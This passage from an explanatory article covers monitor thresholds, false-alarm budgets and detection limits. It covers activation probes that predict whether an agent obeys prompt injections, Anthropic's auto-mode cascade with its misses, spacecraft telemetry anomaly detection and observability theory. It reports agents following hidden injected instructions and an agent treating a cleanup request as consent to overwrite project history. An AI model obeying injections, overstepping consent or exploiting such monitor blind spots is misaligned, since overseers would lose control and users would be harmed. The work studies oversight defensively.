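The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as one case. A monitor may score every command, while a reviewer has to deal with the whole trajectory if any command sets off an alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, an audit of monitors that read activations, sets out the difference. If each check of a harmless trajectory has a false-alarm probability p, and the n checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

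1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a trajectory is 22.6% after five checks, 40.1% after ten and 64.2% after twenty. Keeping that chance at 5% over ten checks would require a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per check.

Real checks are seldom independent, because consecutive commands in one task resemble each other. With ten checks that each have a 5% false alarm rate, the share of trajectories with at least one false alarm can range from 5%, if the same harmless feature sets off every alarm, to 50%, if the false alarms never coincide. An operator therefore can't calculate the rate per trajectory from the rate per check alone, as Gao notes, and has to measure it directly on whole trajectories.

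Even low false-alarm rates add up, because an agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request. At a rate of 0.4% per call, 200 independent checks would give a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. Repeated checks also give the monitor more chances to catch a harmful trajectory, but only if the harmful behaviour lasts for several checks, and a single command can delete a directory.

### How many harmless cases a threshold requires

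An operator sets the threshold by scoring a sample of cases known to be harmless and seeing how high the scores go. However good the monitor is, the operator cannot establish a low false-alarm rate from a small sample. Gao uses a standard statistical result to show how large the sample must be.

Suppose the operator puts the threshold at the highest score in the sample, so that the monitor raises an alarm only above it. This is the most cautious threshold that the sample can justify. Now consider the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The operator's threshold falls below that score, and so allows more than 5% false alarms, only if every case in the sample happened to score below it. One case does so with probability 0.95, and m independent cases all do so with probability 0.95ᵐ. For 95% confidence in the threshold, this probability must be at most 5%:

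0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The operator therefore needs 59 independent harmless cases. With 58, the risk of an unsuitable threshold is still 5.1%.

Testing for a lower false-alarm rate requires a much larger sample. A rate of 0.1% requires 2,995 harmless cases, and the rate at which half the alarms were true in the earlier example requires about 3.3 million. Running the same task many times does not help much, because the runs are not independent. The sample must also come from the same kind of work that the monitor will check in service, and a change of tools or users can make that work different from the sample.

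Even a properly certified threshold guarantees nothing about detection. It may be so high that no harmful case ever reaches it.

### An audit of activation monitors

Gao found an example of this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether tool-using agents follow malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. After a tool returned a result containing such an instruction, a monitor read the agent's activations at its next step and predicted whether the agent would carry out the instruction. Gao ran each test case ten times and counted a case as caught if the monitor raised an alarm on at least one run in which the agent carried out the instruction.

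One monitor averaged the activations over the whole prompt and reached an AUROC of 0.922 on individual runs. Gao had used 100 other harmless cases to set a threshold that would allow a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. At that threshold, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed the hidden instruction. At a threshold set to allow 10%, it caught four.

The two results are compatible because AUROC does not depend on any one threshold. Gao's threshold depended on the few highest-scoring harmless cases in the earlier sample, and no unsafe run in the test scored above that threshold.

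Gao's main monitor, which read the activations at the last token of the prompt, failed differently. It caught 2 of the 38 cases at the 5% setting. At the 10% setting it caught 20, but raised false alarms on 14 of the 75 cases that had at least one safe run (18.7%). Gao calculates that a result this bad would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the test cases resembled those used to set the threshold. A comparison monitor that used only visible information, such as text, caught 22 cases with 15 false alarms, so the activations offered no clear advantage here.

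Gao had decided in advance that the test needed at least 40 unsafe cases, and because it produced only 38, he labels the result insufficiently supported. The shortfall may not matter much, though, because detecting none of the 38 would be very unlikely if the monitor's true detection rate were above about 9%. The test also ran each case ten times, which makes it a stress test rather than an estimate of how the monitor would do when an agent attempts each task once.

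Activations did help in two of the audit's other settings, which were detecting whether a user's message described a high-stakes situation and predicting whether a model was about to refuse a request. In both, Gao compared a monitor that used only text with one that used text and activations.

| Setting | AUROC, text and activations | Detection at the 5% setting, text alone | Detection at the 5% setting, text and activations |
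|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 0.957 | 37.8% | 64.2% |
| Upcoming refusals | 0.935 | 61.3% | 71.9% |

Both combined monitors stayed well within the 5% budget, but neither reached the 80% detection target. Gao chose that target, and for some purposes a monitor that catches 64% of cases while staying this far within the budget would be well worth having.

In a fourth setting, an agent operated business software through a web browser. Only 23 independent harmless cases were available for setting the threshold, and even a 10% budget requires 29. Gao therefore declined to set one, although the monitor had an AUROC of 0.874. Without a threshold, the monitor could not raise any alarms, so its lack of false alarms is not evidence of its quality.

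The monitor with the best AUROC can be worse at the false-alarm rate an operator uses. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor to perform well at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false-alarm rate fell. A similar attempt aimed at the 5% setting made detection worse, so this kind of training does not reliably improve detection.

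### Filtering alarms in stages

Operators with a limited number of reviewers can use a cascade to reduce the cases people must review. A monitor that needs little computation scores every case, a second that needs more examines only the cases the first one flags, and a person reviews those that remain. The first monitor could be a probe, which adds little computation because it uses activations the model has already produced.

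Auto mode is a cascade of this kind, and Anthropic has published error rates for each stage. Rules first let through actions with little potential for harm, such as reading files. A language model, instructed to block when in doubt, then classifies each remaining action with a single yes-or-no token. If the result is to block, the same model evaluates the action again, this time writing out its reasoning before deciding.

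| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 examples, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, it interpreted a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

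If a second stage worked equally well on the 10 million trajectories above, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 470 and keep eight of the nine true ones. Review time would fall from 2,500 hours to about 120. The reviewers would also have an easier task, since one alarm in 60 would be true instead of one in 1,100.

Anthropic further reduces human effort by sending most alarms to the agent instead of a person. When the monitor blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. The system alerts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm then usually leads to just one extra attempt, so a higher false-alarm rate is acceptable. This suits actions that can wait or have a substitute. It would work less well if the monitor blocked a spacecraft's urgent manoeuvre to avoid a collision.

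A cascade cannot recover a harmful case that its first stage lets through, because no later stage sees it. The first monitor's detection rate is an upper limit for the whole system, and an operator can only raise it by sending more cases to the second stage. Adding stages also helps less when they share a weakness. Anthropic's two stages use the same model on the same input, with only the final instruction changed, so if one would classify a harmful action as harmless, the other may well do the same.

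The people who review alarms at the final stage are still subject to the effects that Mackworth and Wolfe measured, even if true alarms are less rare there. Each stage also takes time. A second check by a model can delay a command by seconds, but a 15-minute human review of every flagged command would hold up most work.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the circumstances, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, and correctly interpret its output. They must also be able to override that output or stop the system, and should remain aware of the tendency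 to rely on the output too much.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety law covers.

Article 14 sets no maximum number of alarms per reviewer and no minimum detection rate. A provider could supply a stop button and a full display of the system's activity to someone who has no time to use either properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it. The paper would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.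 An approval log can't show whether oversight does this, but an operator can get better evidence by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

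## How does software detect anomalies by comparing telemetry with a prediction?

Most monitors that compare telemetry with a prediction work through the same steps:

1. A model predicts the next value of a channel.
2. The software subtracts the prediction from the measured value to get the prediction error, usually ignoring the sign.
3. It smooths the errors by averaging each one with those before it.
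4. It sets a threshold from the errors that occurred in normal operation.
5. It raises an alarm when the smoothed error passes the threshold.

The table below shows an invented battery temperature over six minutes. Each smoothed error is 0.3 times the current error plus 0.7 times the previous smoothed error, and the threshold is 0.8.

| Minute | Predicted (°C) | Measured (°C) | Prediction error | Smoothed error | Alarm |
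|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0 | 21.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | no |
| 2 | 21.1 | 23.1 | 2.0 | 0.74 | no |
| 3 | 21.2 | 21.0 | 0.2 | 0.58 | no |
| 4 | 21.3 | 21.4 | 0.1 | 0.43 | no |
| 5 | 21.4 | 22.8 | 1.4 | 0.72 | no |
| 6 | 21.5 | 23.0 | 1.5 | 0.96 | yes |

The largest single error, in minute 2, doesn't set off an alarm because the next reading is normal. The errors in minutes 5 and 6 are smaller but set off an alarm because there are two in a row. Smoothing is useful because models rarely predict a sudden jump exactly, even when the jump is normal. However, smoothing delays alarms by a reading or more, and the monitor may miss a fault that shows up in only one reading.

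### Limits and equations of motion

Limit checks use the crudest prediction, that a value will stay within a fixed range. Hundman and colleagues reported in 2018 that these checks were still the most widely used method in the aerospace industry, because they need little computation, suit almost any channel and are easy to understand. Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* that many operators still rely on them. But experts have to revise each range as the spacecraft ages.

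Physics allows a much narrower prediction. If a satellite turning at 1.50 degrees per second fires a thruster that should add 0.50, the equations of motion predict a rate of 2.00. A Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, combines such predictions with noisy measurements and tracks how uncertain both are.

If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.03 and the sensor 0.04, the variances add up, and the gap between prediction and measurement should have a standard deviation of

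√(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05

The usual test divides the prediction error by its expected standard deviation, here 0.05, and squares the result. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the engineers have estimated its size correctly, the squared value exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time on a healthy satellite. With a predicted rate of 2.00, a measured rate of 2.12 gives (0.12 / 0.05)² = 5.76, which passes. A rate of 2.15 gives 9, which raises an alarm. If the thruster had not fired, the sensor would still read about 1.50 and the result would be 100. A limit check would miss this failure because 1.50 was the normal rate a moment earlier.

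With one reading per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 864 false alarms a day, so operators need a stricter threshold or a test that combines many readings. One such test averages the errors. In a healthy system with a correct model, positive and negative errors cancel over time, so a long run of errors with the same sign indicates that either the model or the satellite has changed.

After each reading, the filter also moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. The fraction it moves is the prediction's variance divided by the total variance. Here that is 0.0009 / 0.0025 = 0.36, so a reading of 2.12 moves the estimate from 2.00 to about 2.04. This correction lets the filter follow real changes that its equations leave out, but the filter will also follow a sensor whose error is slowly growing.

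### Models of components

Engineers use model-based diagnosis to work out which part has failed, because an alarm on a channel does not identify it. The method relies on a description of each component and the ways it can fail. NASA's Ames Research Center developed one such program, Livingstone, in the 1990s. In its model, a valve might be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed, and each mode has expected effects on pressure and flow. The program predicts what the sensors should show after a command. If the readings differ, it searches for the most probable combination of failures that would explain them.

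Suppose the spacecraft commands a valve to open, but the flow sensor and the pressure sensor behind it both stay at zero. Assume the probability of a stuck valve is 1 in 1,000 and the probability of a failed sensor is 1 in 500. A stuck valve explains both readings with one failure. Otherwise, both sensors must have failed independently, which has a probability of 1 in 250,000. The stuck valve is therefore 250 times as likely, although neither sensor measures the valve's position.

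NASA tested Livingstone on the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. Engineers simulated several faults, including a thruster stuck off and a sensor giving false readings, and the software identified and worked around them. The test showed that the reasoning worked in flight, but because the engineers had chosen the faults, it didn't show that the model covered everything that could break. Experts have to write such a model for every spacecraft, and a model that describes valves as open or closed can't easily represent a part that wears out gradually.

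### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulation detailed enough to stand in for a particular vehicle. It can predict many channels at once, and engineers can run it before the vehicle acts.

In December 2025, JPL used a digital twin to check commands for the Mars rover Perseverance when an AI model planned its route for the first time. Anthropic's Claude analysed orbital images and slope data and produced a path with waypoints, a job that human planners normally do. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that engineers ran the resulting commands through the rover's digital twin and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending them to Mars. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

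The engineers ran this check before the drive, using telemetry from the simulated rover, to make sure that the commands were fully compatible with the flight software. Such a check can catch a command that would put the rover into a bad state, but not a motor that has failed on the real rover since the last update or an obstacle that the simulation does not contain.

Checking in advance is still the best protection available at Mars's distance from Earth. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the signal's travel time as about twenty minutes, though it would be about twelve and a half at JPL's average distance of 225 million kilometres. Either way, the rover has already acted by the time anyone on Earth could see a prediction error and respond.

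### JPL's learned predictor

Equations, component models and digital twins all require engineers to write down how the spacecraft works. A learned predictor is trained on past telemetry instead. The standard example became the system now known as Telemanom, which Hundman and colleagues published in 2018. They built it for the Mars rover Curiosity and SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture.

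The predictor is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries numbers forward as a memory. JPL trained a separate LSTM for each channel, partly because LSTMs are poor at predicting many channels at once. Separate networks also let an engineer trace an alarm to a channel immediately. Each network predicted the channel's next value from its last 250 values and a record of which onboard modules had sent or received commands. The average error was 5.9% of the channel's normalised range.

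The threshold adapts to each channel's recent errors. The software tries thresholds between 2.5 and 10 standard deviations above the mean smoothed error and gives each one a score:

score = (Δμ/μ + Δσ/σ) / (n + k²)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the smoothed errors, and Δμ and Δσ are the amounts by which they fall if the software removes every error above the threshold. There are n such errors, and they form k separate stretches. The software uses the threshold with the highest score. Scores are higher for thresholds that separate a few large errors from the rest, and lower for those that would raise many alarms.

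The next step, pruning, removes alarms that barely stand out. The software sorts the peak errors from largest to smallest, adds the highest normal error to the end of the list, and calculates the percentage drop from each value to the next. In an example from the paper, the peaks are 0.01396 and 0.01072, and the highest normal error is 0.00994. The first drop is 23% and the second is 7%. With a minimum drop of 10%, the first peak remains an anomaly and the software reclassifies the second as normal.

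To test the system, the researchers searched 47 of JPL's incident reports for problems visible in telemetry and found 105 anomalies in 82 channels. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Anomalies detected | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pruning | 89 of 105 | about 93 | 48.9% | 84.8% |
| With pruning | 84 of 105 | about 12 | 87.5% | 80.0% |

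Pruning thus removed about 81 false alarms and lost five detections. Another threshold, which assumed that the errors were normally distributed, reached the same precision but a recall of only 66.7%. The errors failed a normality test in every channel, which suggests that other monitors whose thresholds rely on that assumption, including the Kalman test above, may be unreliable.

The software detected 90.3% of point anomalies, where the value is extreme, and 69.0% of contextual anomalies, where the value is abnormal only for the time it occurs. Contextual anomalies made up 41% of the total, and a limit check would miss most of them.

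Hundman and colleagues considered their precision figure too optimistic. They tested the system on about five days of data around each known anomaly, as if every channel had one every five days. They also left out channels without anomalies, which can only add false alarms. In a pilot on SMAP, the system monitored more than 700 channels and found several confirmed anomalies from October 2017 onwards. But false alarms were a major obstacle to wider use. The system processed over a million values a day, and the researchers found that even a couple of fruitless investigations could put engineers off using it.

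### Tests that flatter detectors

JPL released its data, and researchers used it for years to compare detectors. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, in *European Space Agency Dataset and Benchmark for Real-World Anomaly Detection*, the peer-reviewed version of their benchmark paper, summarise what critics have found wrong with it. The most prominent critics, Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh, argued that progress in the field was partly an illusion. They had four complaints about popular datasets:

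- Many anomalies are trivial, meaning that a line or two of ordinary code can find them.
- Anomalies are far more common than in real operation.
- The labels are inconsistent, so a detector may lose points for being right.
- Anomalies tend to come near the end of a recording, because recordings often stop when something breaks. A detector that simply flags the end would do well.

Common scoring rules have also inflated results. One rule, point adjustment, counts every sample in an anomaly as detected if the detector flags any of them. Suppose a recording has 10,000 samples, including one 1,000-sample anomaly, and a detector flags 1% of samples at random. It will flag about 10 samples inside the anomaly and 90 outside. Without point adjustment, its precision is 10% and its recall is 1%. With point adjustment, it has 1,000 correct detections and 90 false ones, so its precision rises to 92%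 and its recall to 100%.

Hundman and colleagues had not used this rule. They counted whole events, so the random detector would get one true event and up to 90 false ones. Kotowski and colleagues defend event counting because it gives a short anomaly the same weight as a long one, and because operators only need to know roughly where to look. They add that it has a loophole of its own. A detector that raises one continuous alarm overlaps every anomaly and has no separate false events, so its precision is perfect. They close the loophole by multiplying precision by the share of normal time without an alarm:

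corrected precision = TP / (TP + FP) × (1 − false-alarm time / normal time)

where TP is the number of true events detected and FP the number of false ones. The continuous alarm now scores zero.

The complaint about trivial anomalies is harder to settle. Most limit checks would miss the 41% of JPL's anomalies that were contextual, though a short program that compares successive readings might find some of them. The anomalies also came from real incident reports, and an operator wants an alarm for an obvious fault as much as for a subtle one, so easy cases belong in a test of whether a monitor is useful. But they do little to show that a complicated detector is better than a simple one, which is what researchers mostly used the data for.

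### The European benchmark

The European Space Agency's benchmark is an attempt to fix these problems with better data. It contains telemetry from three missions, which operations engineers and machine-learning specialists labelled channel by channel. The researchers excluded the third mission from comparisons because its few anomalies were trivial and its record had many gaps.

| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
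|---|---|---|
| Duration | 14 years | 3.5 years |
| Channels (monitored for anomalies) | 76 (58) | 100 (47) |
| Data points | 775 million | 777 million |
| Anomalies | 118 | 31 |
| Rare nominal events | 78 | 613 |
| Share of points in labelled events | 1.80% | 0.58% |

A rare nominal event is an unusual change that operators expected or planned, such as a manoeuvre or calibration. Detectors are trained on the first half of each mission and tested on the second half, so they cannot learn from later data. An easier version of the test uses six channels from Mission 1 and eleven from Mission 2.

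The main score is F0.5, which combines corrected precision P and recall R but gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

The table lists the best detectors that Kotowski and colleagues tested. They adapted JPL's system to the benchmark and ran it with and without pruning.

| Test | Best detector | Corrected precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, six channels | JPL's system, pruned | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.786 |
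| Mission 1, all channels | JPL's system, pruned | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.061 |
| Mission 2, eleven channels | Windowed isolation forest | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.949 |
| Mission 2, all channels | Principal component classifier | 0.064 | 0.997 | 0.079 |

The two methods that did best on Mission 2 were an isolation forest, which flags data that a few random splits can separate from the rest, and a principal component classifier, which flags combinations of values that break the usual correlations between channels. Neither predicts the next value. JPL's system, which does, performed worse there because the mission's data has no clear repeating pattern and many of its events follow commands that the predictor could not anticipate.

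All the detectors did badly on the full set of channels. Each extra channel is another chance for a false alarm, and a disturbance in one can spread to others that depend on it. The researchers concluded that widely used detectors were not yet suitable for effective deployment, but they had mostly kept the default settings, so careful tuning could improve the results.

The high score of 0.949 may overstate how well the software detects anomalies. The test also counts rare nominal events as targets, because none of the detectors can distinguish them from anomalies, and Mission 2 has about twenty such events for every anomaly. The isolation forest mostly detected sudden jumps caused by planned operations. When Kotowski and colleagues scored the anomalies alone, no detector accurately identified all nine in the test half of Mission 2. On Mission 1, by contrast, the pruned JPL system scored 0.968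 for anomalies alone on the six channels, according to the researchers' earlier preprint.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The agency also held a public competition on a separate, hidden stretch of Mission 1 data. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes an entry that ranked first on the 35% of the test set used to give contestants feedback, with a score of 0.931, and third on the rest, with 0.853. In later runs, one version scored 0.90 on the rest but only 0.856 on the feedback portion, so contestants choosing by feedback scores would not have picked it.

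Some software learns from labelled examples instead of predicting the next value. It compares short windows of telemetry with patterns taken from known anomalies. This works well when faults recur, but there is less reason to expect it to catch a fault unlike any in the training data.

A detector that needs no labels can start much earlier in a mission. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that are retrained every month on the previous month's data. The Mission 1 detector uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a stretch of telemetry and then rebuilds it, so reconstruction error replaces prediction error. The Mission 2 detector groups similar operating conditions and flags data far from any group. The F0.5 scores on all channels were 0.700 for Mission 1 and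 0.698 for Mission 2.

These results are far above the original ones, though the researchers acknowledge that the different training schedule prevents a direct comparison. They also chose a method for each mission after analysing its complete record, which an operator in the second month of a flight would not have. The detector missed 59% of events on Mission 1, and on Mission 2 an operator would have seen a false alarm in progress for 20% of the normal time.

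Nguyen and colleagues report an F0.5 of 0.781 on all channels of Mission 1 with a graph attention network, which learns how strongly each channel depends on others. They used event precision without the correction, so their result isn't comparable with the benchmark's results. The paper also seems to contain errors. Its accuracy formula would give about 56% for this detector's precision and recall, but the paper lists 98%, and it lists the same row of results for another network under two missions.

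Prediction models have also become efficient enough to run on board spacecraft. In *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (2026) replaced the LSTM in JPL's scheme with a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in the signal. It outperformed two alternatives on the European data, with a corrected F0.5 of 0.927. A reduced version scored 0.888 and needed only 59 KB of memory, about 0.4% of the memory on a typical CubeSat, a small satellite built to a standard size. An onboard monitor can raise an alarm without waiting for a radio link, so it has a better chance of working in real time.

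*The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry* (Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues, 2024) provides labelled telemetry from OPS-SAT, a small experimental satellite (a CubeSat) that the European Space Agency operated until May 2024. Allegrini and Pompei note that this benchmark also relies on simple statistics of short windows, such as their mean and variance.

### Why a good match does not prove health

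A small prediction error means the telemetry is close to what the model predicted. To conclude that the spacecraft is healthy, an operator also has to assume that the model predicts only healthy behaviour and that a fault would change the telemetry, and either assumption can be wrong.

Software can miss a fault that was present in its training data. If a sensor has read two degrees too high since launch, a learned predictor will reproduce the error, so the readings will match the prediction. The European benchmark deliberately leaves anomalies in its training data because real archives contain them. Alcarria and colleagues remove extreme values before each monthly training run. This helps with brief faults, but readings from a fault that lasts all month make up most of the data, so they aren't extreme.

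Slow drift can escape in a similar way. Take the Kalman filter above and suppose the rate sensor drifts by 0.01 degrees per second with every reading. The filter moves its estimate 36% of the way towards each measurement, so the prediction error settles at

0.01 / 0.36 ≈ 0.028

This is about half a standard deviation, so the test on single readings will rarely detect it. After 100 readings, the sensor is wrong by one degree per second. The average of those 100 errors would reveal the drift, because random noise largely cancels in an average. If the drift were ten times slower, the same test would need roughly 2,000 readings.

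Retraining has the same effect over a longer period. JPL retrained its predictors every three days and Alcarria and colleagues retrain monthly, so the latest drift becomes part of what each new model predicts. Operators still need to retrain, because normal telemetry changes too. In Mission 1, three groups of channels changed markedly in the last 18 months, and an old model would have raised false alarms throughout that period. An operator could run an early model beside the current one and investigate when their predictions diverge, but would still have to decide whether the cause was ordinary ageing or a fault.

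Conversely, new but harmless activity produces a large prediction error in a healthy spacecraft. On Mission 2, only 31 of 644 unusual events (5%) were real anomalies, so a detector that flagged all of them and nothing else would still have been wrong 95% of the time. The European operators accept one alarm for the first harmless event of each kind but want none for later ones, so a monitor must learn from their judgments after it enters service. None of the standard detectors that Kotowski and colleagues considered met all their requirements, and the inability to learn in this way was a common shortcoming.

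Some faults also leave the measured channels unchanged. Hundman and colleagues found that only some of JPL's recorded incidents appeared in specific telemetry channels, and they tested their system only on those. The 80% recall therefore applies only to anomalies visible in telemetry, and recall across all incidents must be lower. A better predictor would not detect the other incidents, because its input lacks the necessary information. Control theory addresses whether any set of measurements could supply that information.

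### Routine missions and open-ended work

JPL's system worked better on the SMAP satellite, which repeats the same measurements every orbit, than on the Curiosity rover, which drives, drills, takes pictures and tries things it has not done before.

| | SMAP | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error | 5.5% | 6.8% |
| Recall, all anomalies | 85.5% | 69.4% |
| Recall, contextual anomalies | 76.0% | 58.8% |
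| Precision | 85.5% | 92.6% |

The difference in average error is small, and precision was higher for Curiosity, so the main weakness was missed anomalies. The researchers attribute this to limited training data that did not include some of the rover's activities. If normal activity produces large errors, the threshold has to be high, and the errors from a moderate fault stay below it.

They proposed giving the predictor more detail about each command, since its input had identified only the module involved, not the command's purpose. They also suggested training on past periods with activities similar to those planned. Both remedies depend on a schedule of upcoming activities, which mission planners have because they write the rover's commands.

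A general-purpose coding agent has no such schedule, because its work changes with every user and each tool call depends on the result of the one before. A monitor trained on past trajectories would probably make large prediction errors on many harmless new tasks. Raising the threshold to stay within the alarm budget would also hide some harmful actions. Others would never stand out because they look like routine work. Deleting files, for example, is common in ordinary cleanup. Monitors that look for unusual activations have the same problem.

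A monitor could use a language model's token probabilities to flag improbable text as an anomaly. If the monitor uses the same model as the agent, the agent's text will usually look probable, because the program sampled it from those probabilities. Using a different model avoids this problem, but its probabilities would still measure how unusual the text is rather than how harmful it is.

Prediction is more promising for agents with narrow jobs. If an agent that handles refunds always looks up an order, checks a rule and issues a payment, a request to change a customer's password is a clear departure. An operator can make a broader agent more predictable by requiring it to submit a plan first. The harness can then hold any tool call that the plan does not cover. This would catch departures from the plan, but a reviewer would still have to notice a harmful plan.

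## What can measurements determine about an internal state, even in principle?

Some of the incidents in JPL's files did not appear in any specific telemetry channel, so no predictor could have found them there. Control theory has an exact test for whether measurements contain enough information to work out the internal state. Rudolf Kalman developed it around the time he published his filter.

Lehigh University's *State Space Control* calls a system without inputs observable if a finite record of its outputs determines the state it started in. Stanford's *Observability and state estimation* explains that known inputs do not change whether a system is observable, because an engineer can calculate their effect and subtract it.

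### Position and velocity

The test is simplest for a linear system, where multiplying the current state by a fixed matrix gives the next one:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Here x is a list of n state values, A moves the state forward by one step, and C describes what the sensors measure. The first reading is C x(0), the second is CA x(0), the third is CA² x(0), and so on. Stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, which means the first n readings give n independent equations for the n unknown values in x(0). If those readings do not determine x(0), taking more will not help.

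Suppose a body moves in a straight line at constant velocity, with one reading per second. Its state is its position p and its velocity v. Each second, p grows by v.

| Sensor measures | First reading | Second reading | Independent equations | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | p | p + v | 2 | yes |
| Velocity | v | v | 1 | no |
| Position plus velocity | p + v | p + 2v | 2 | yes |

If position readings taken one second apart are 100 and 103 metres, the velocity must be 3 metres per second. Velocity readings of 3, 3 and 3 fit a body that started at 100 metres and one that started at 5,000 metres equally well, and neither a year of readings nor a more precise sensor would distinguish them. Someone who knew the starting position from another source could add the distance travelled to find the current position. The third row, from the course notes *Output feedback control, Observability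 and observer design*, shows that a sensor can reveal both values without measuring either one separately.

The same test applies to faulty sensors. Suppose a satellite turns at a constant rate and its gyroscope adds an unknown constant offset to every reading. Each reading is the sum of the rate and the offset, so no record of the readings can separate them. A second gyroscope with its own unknown offset would reveal only the difference between the two offsets. A star camera would measure the direction the satellite is facing. The change in direction over time gives the true rate, and subtracting that rate from the gyroscope's reading gives the offset.

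The condition does not account for measurement noise. If each position reading of the moving body has a standard deviation of one metre, the velocity calculated from two readings a second apart has a standard deviation of about 1.4 metres per second. With readings 100 seconds apart, it falls to about 0.014 metres per second. Even when a state is observable, measuring it accurately may therefore take too long for an operator to act on it in real time.

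### Observers and wrong models

In engineering, an observer is software that estimates a system's internal state from its outputs. It runs a model alongside the real system and uses the prediction error to correct its estimate. The Kalman filter is one example.

After each position reading, a simple observer for the moving body could change its velocity estimate by a quarter of the prediction error, then add the new estimate to the reading to predict the next position. If the first velocity estimate is 3 metres per second too low, the error falls to 2.25 after one correction, to about 1.69 after two, and keeps shrinking towards zero.

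This works because the body moves as the model assumes. If the body speeds up by 0.1 metres per second every second, the velocity estimate must rise by 0.1 at each step to keep up. Each step changes the estimate by a quarter of the prediction error, so the error settles at 0.4 metres. An engineer who sees the same error at every reading can infer that the model is wrong.

Other mistakes do not show up in the prediction error. If the position sensor overstates every distance by 2%, a body moving at 3 metres per second appears to move at 3.06. The readings still fit a constant velocity, so the prediction error falls to zero while the estimate stays wrong. An observer that receives only velocity readings can predict them perfectly even if its position estimate is off by 5,000 metres. A prediction error of zero rules out only those models and states that would have produced different readings.

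### Faults that leave the same record

Many logs record events instead of measured quantities. *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (1995), by Meera Sampath and colleagues, gave the standard definition of diagnosability for systems that produce such logs. A type of fault is diagnosable if an observer can always detect it with certainty within some fixed number of events after it occurs.

Consider a satellite heater that a relay switches on and off, with a log that records only the commands:

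- In normal operation, the computer commands "on", the relay closes, the computer commands "off", and the relay opens.
- In the faulty case, the computer commands "on", the relay closes and welds itself shut, and the computer commands "off".

Both paths leave the record "on, off". If the commands continue in the same way, no analysis of this log will reveal the fault. A temperature sensor on the heater would, because the heater stays hot on only one path.

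*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, gives four small examples. In each, a healthy system shows the signal p at every step, and the log never records the error directly. The table shows the records when an error occurs at the third step.

| Record without an error | Record with an error | When the observer can be certain |
|---|---|---|
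| p p p p p p … | p p p p r r … | two steps after the error |
| p p p p p p … | p p p p p p … | never |
| p p p p p p … | p p – p p p … | immediately |
| p p p p p p … | p p p … p r r … | eventually, with no limit on the wait |

In the third row, the only evidence is a missing entry, so the observer has to know how many entries there should be. Without timestamps or sequence numbers in the log, the observer couldn't see that an entry was missing and would miss the error. The fourth system meets Bollig's basic definition of diagnosability but not the one by Sampath and colleagues, because there is no limit on how long the signal r can take to appear. Even a fixed delay can be too long for real-time monitoring. If the first system's error causes damage after one step, the observer becomes certain of the error one step too late.

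Designers sometimes want a system to behave like the second row, to keep an event private. Bollig calls a system opaque if an observer can never be sure that a secret event has happened. A system that hides the event from an eavesdropper also hides it from a monitor with the same view.

### Properties that no finite record can settle

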